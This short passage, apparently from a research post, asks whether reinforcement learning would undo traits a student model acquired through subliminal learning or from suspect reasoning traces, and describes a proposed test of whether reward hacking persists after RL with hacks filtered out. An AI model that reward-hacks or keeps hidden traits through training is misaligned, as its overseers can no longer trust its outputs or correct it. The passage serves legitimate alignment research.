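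RL is least likely to correct traits that appear only outside its training tasks. For example, a student that answers Michael in German may never do so while solving mathematics problems, so the reward would not discourage it. A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model could also preserve the trait along with the skills. No published experiment seems to have trained a student with RL after subliminal learning, or after training on correct solutions with suspect reasoning. A reader of Azarbal and colleagues' post proposed the second test, with hacks filtered out throughout RL. If the student still hacked more than a control afterwards, rewarding only honest outcomes would not have been enough to undo what it had learned from the reasoning.
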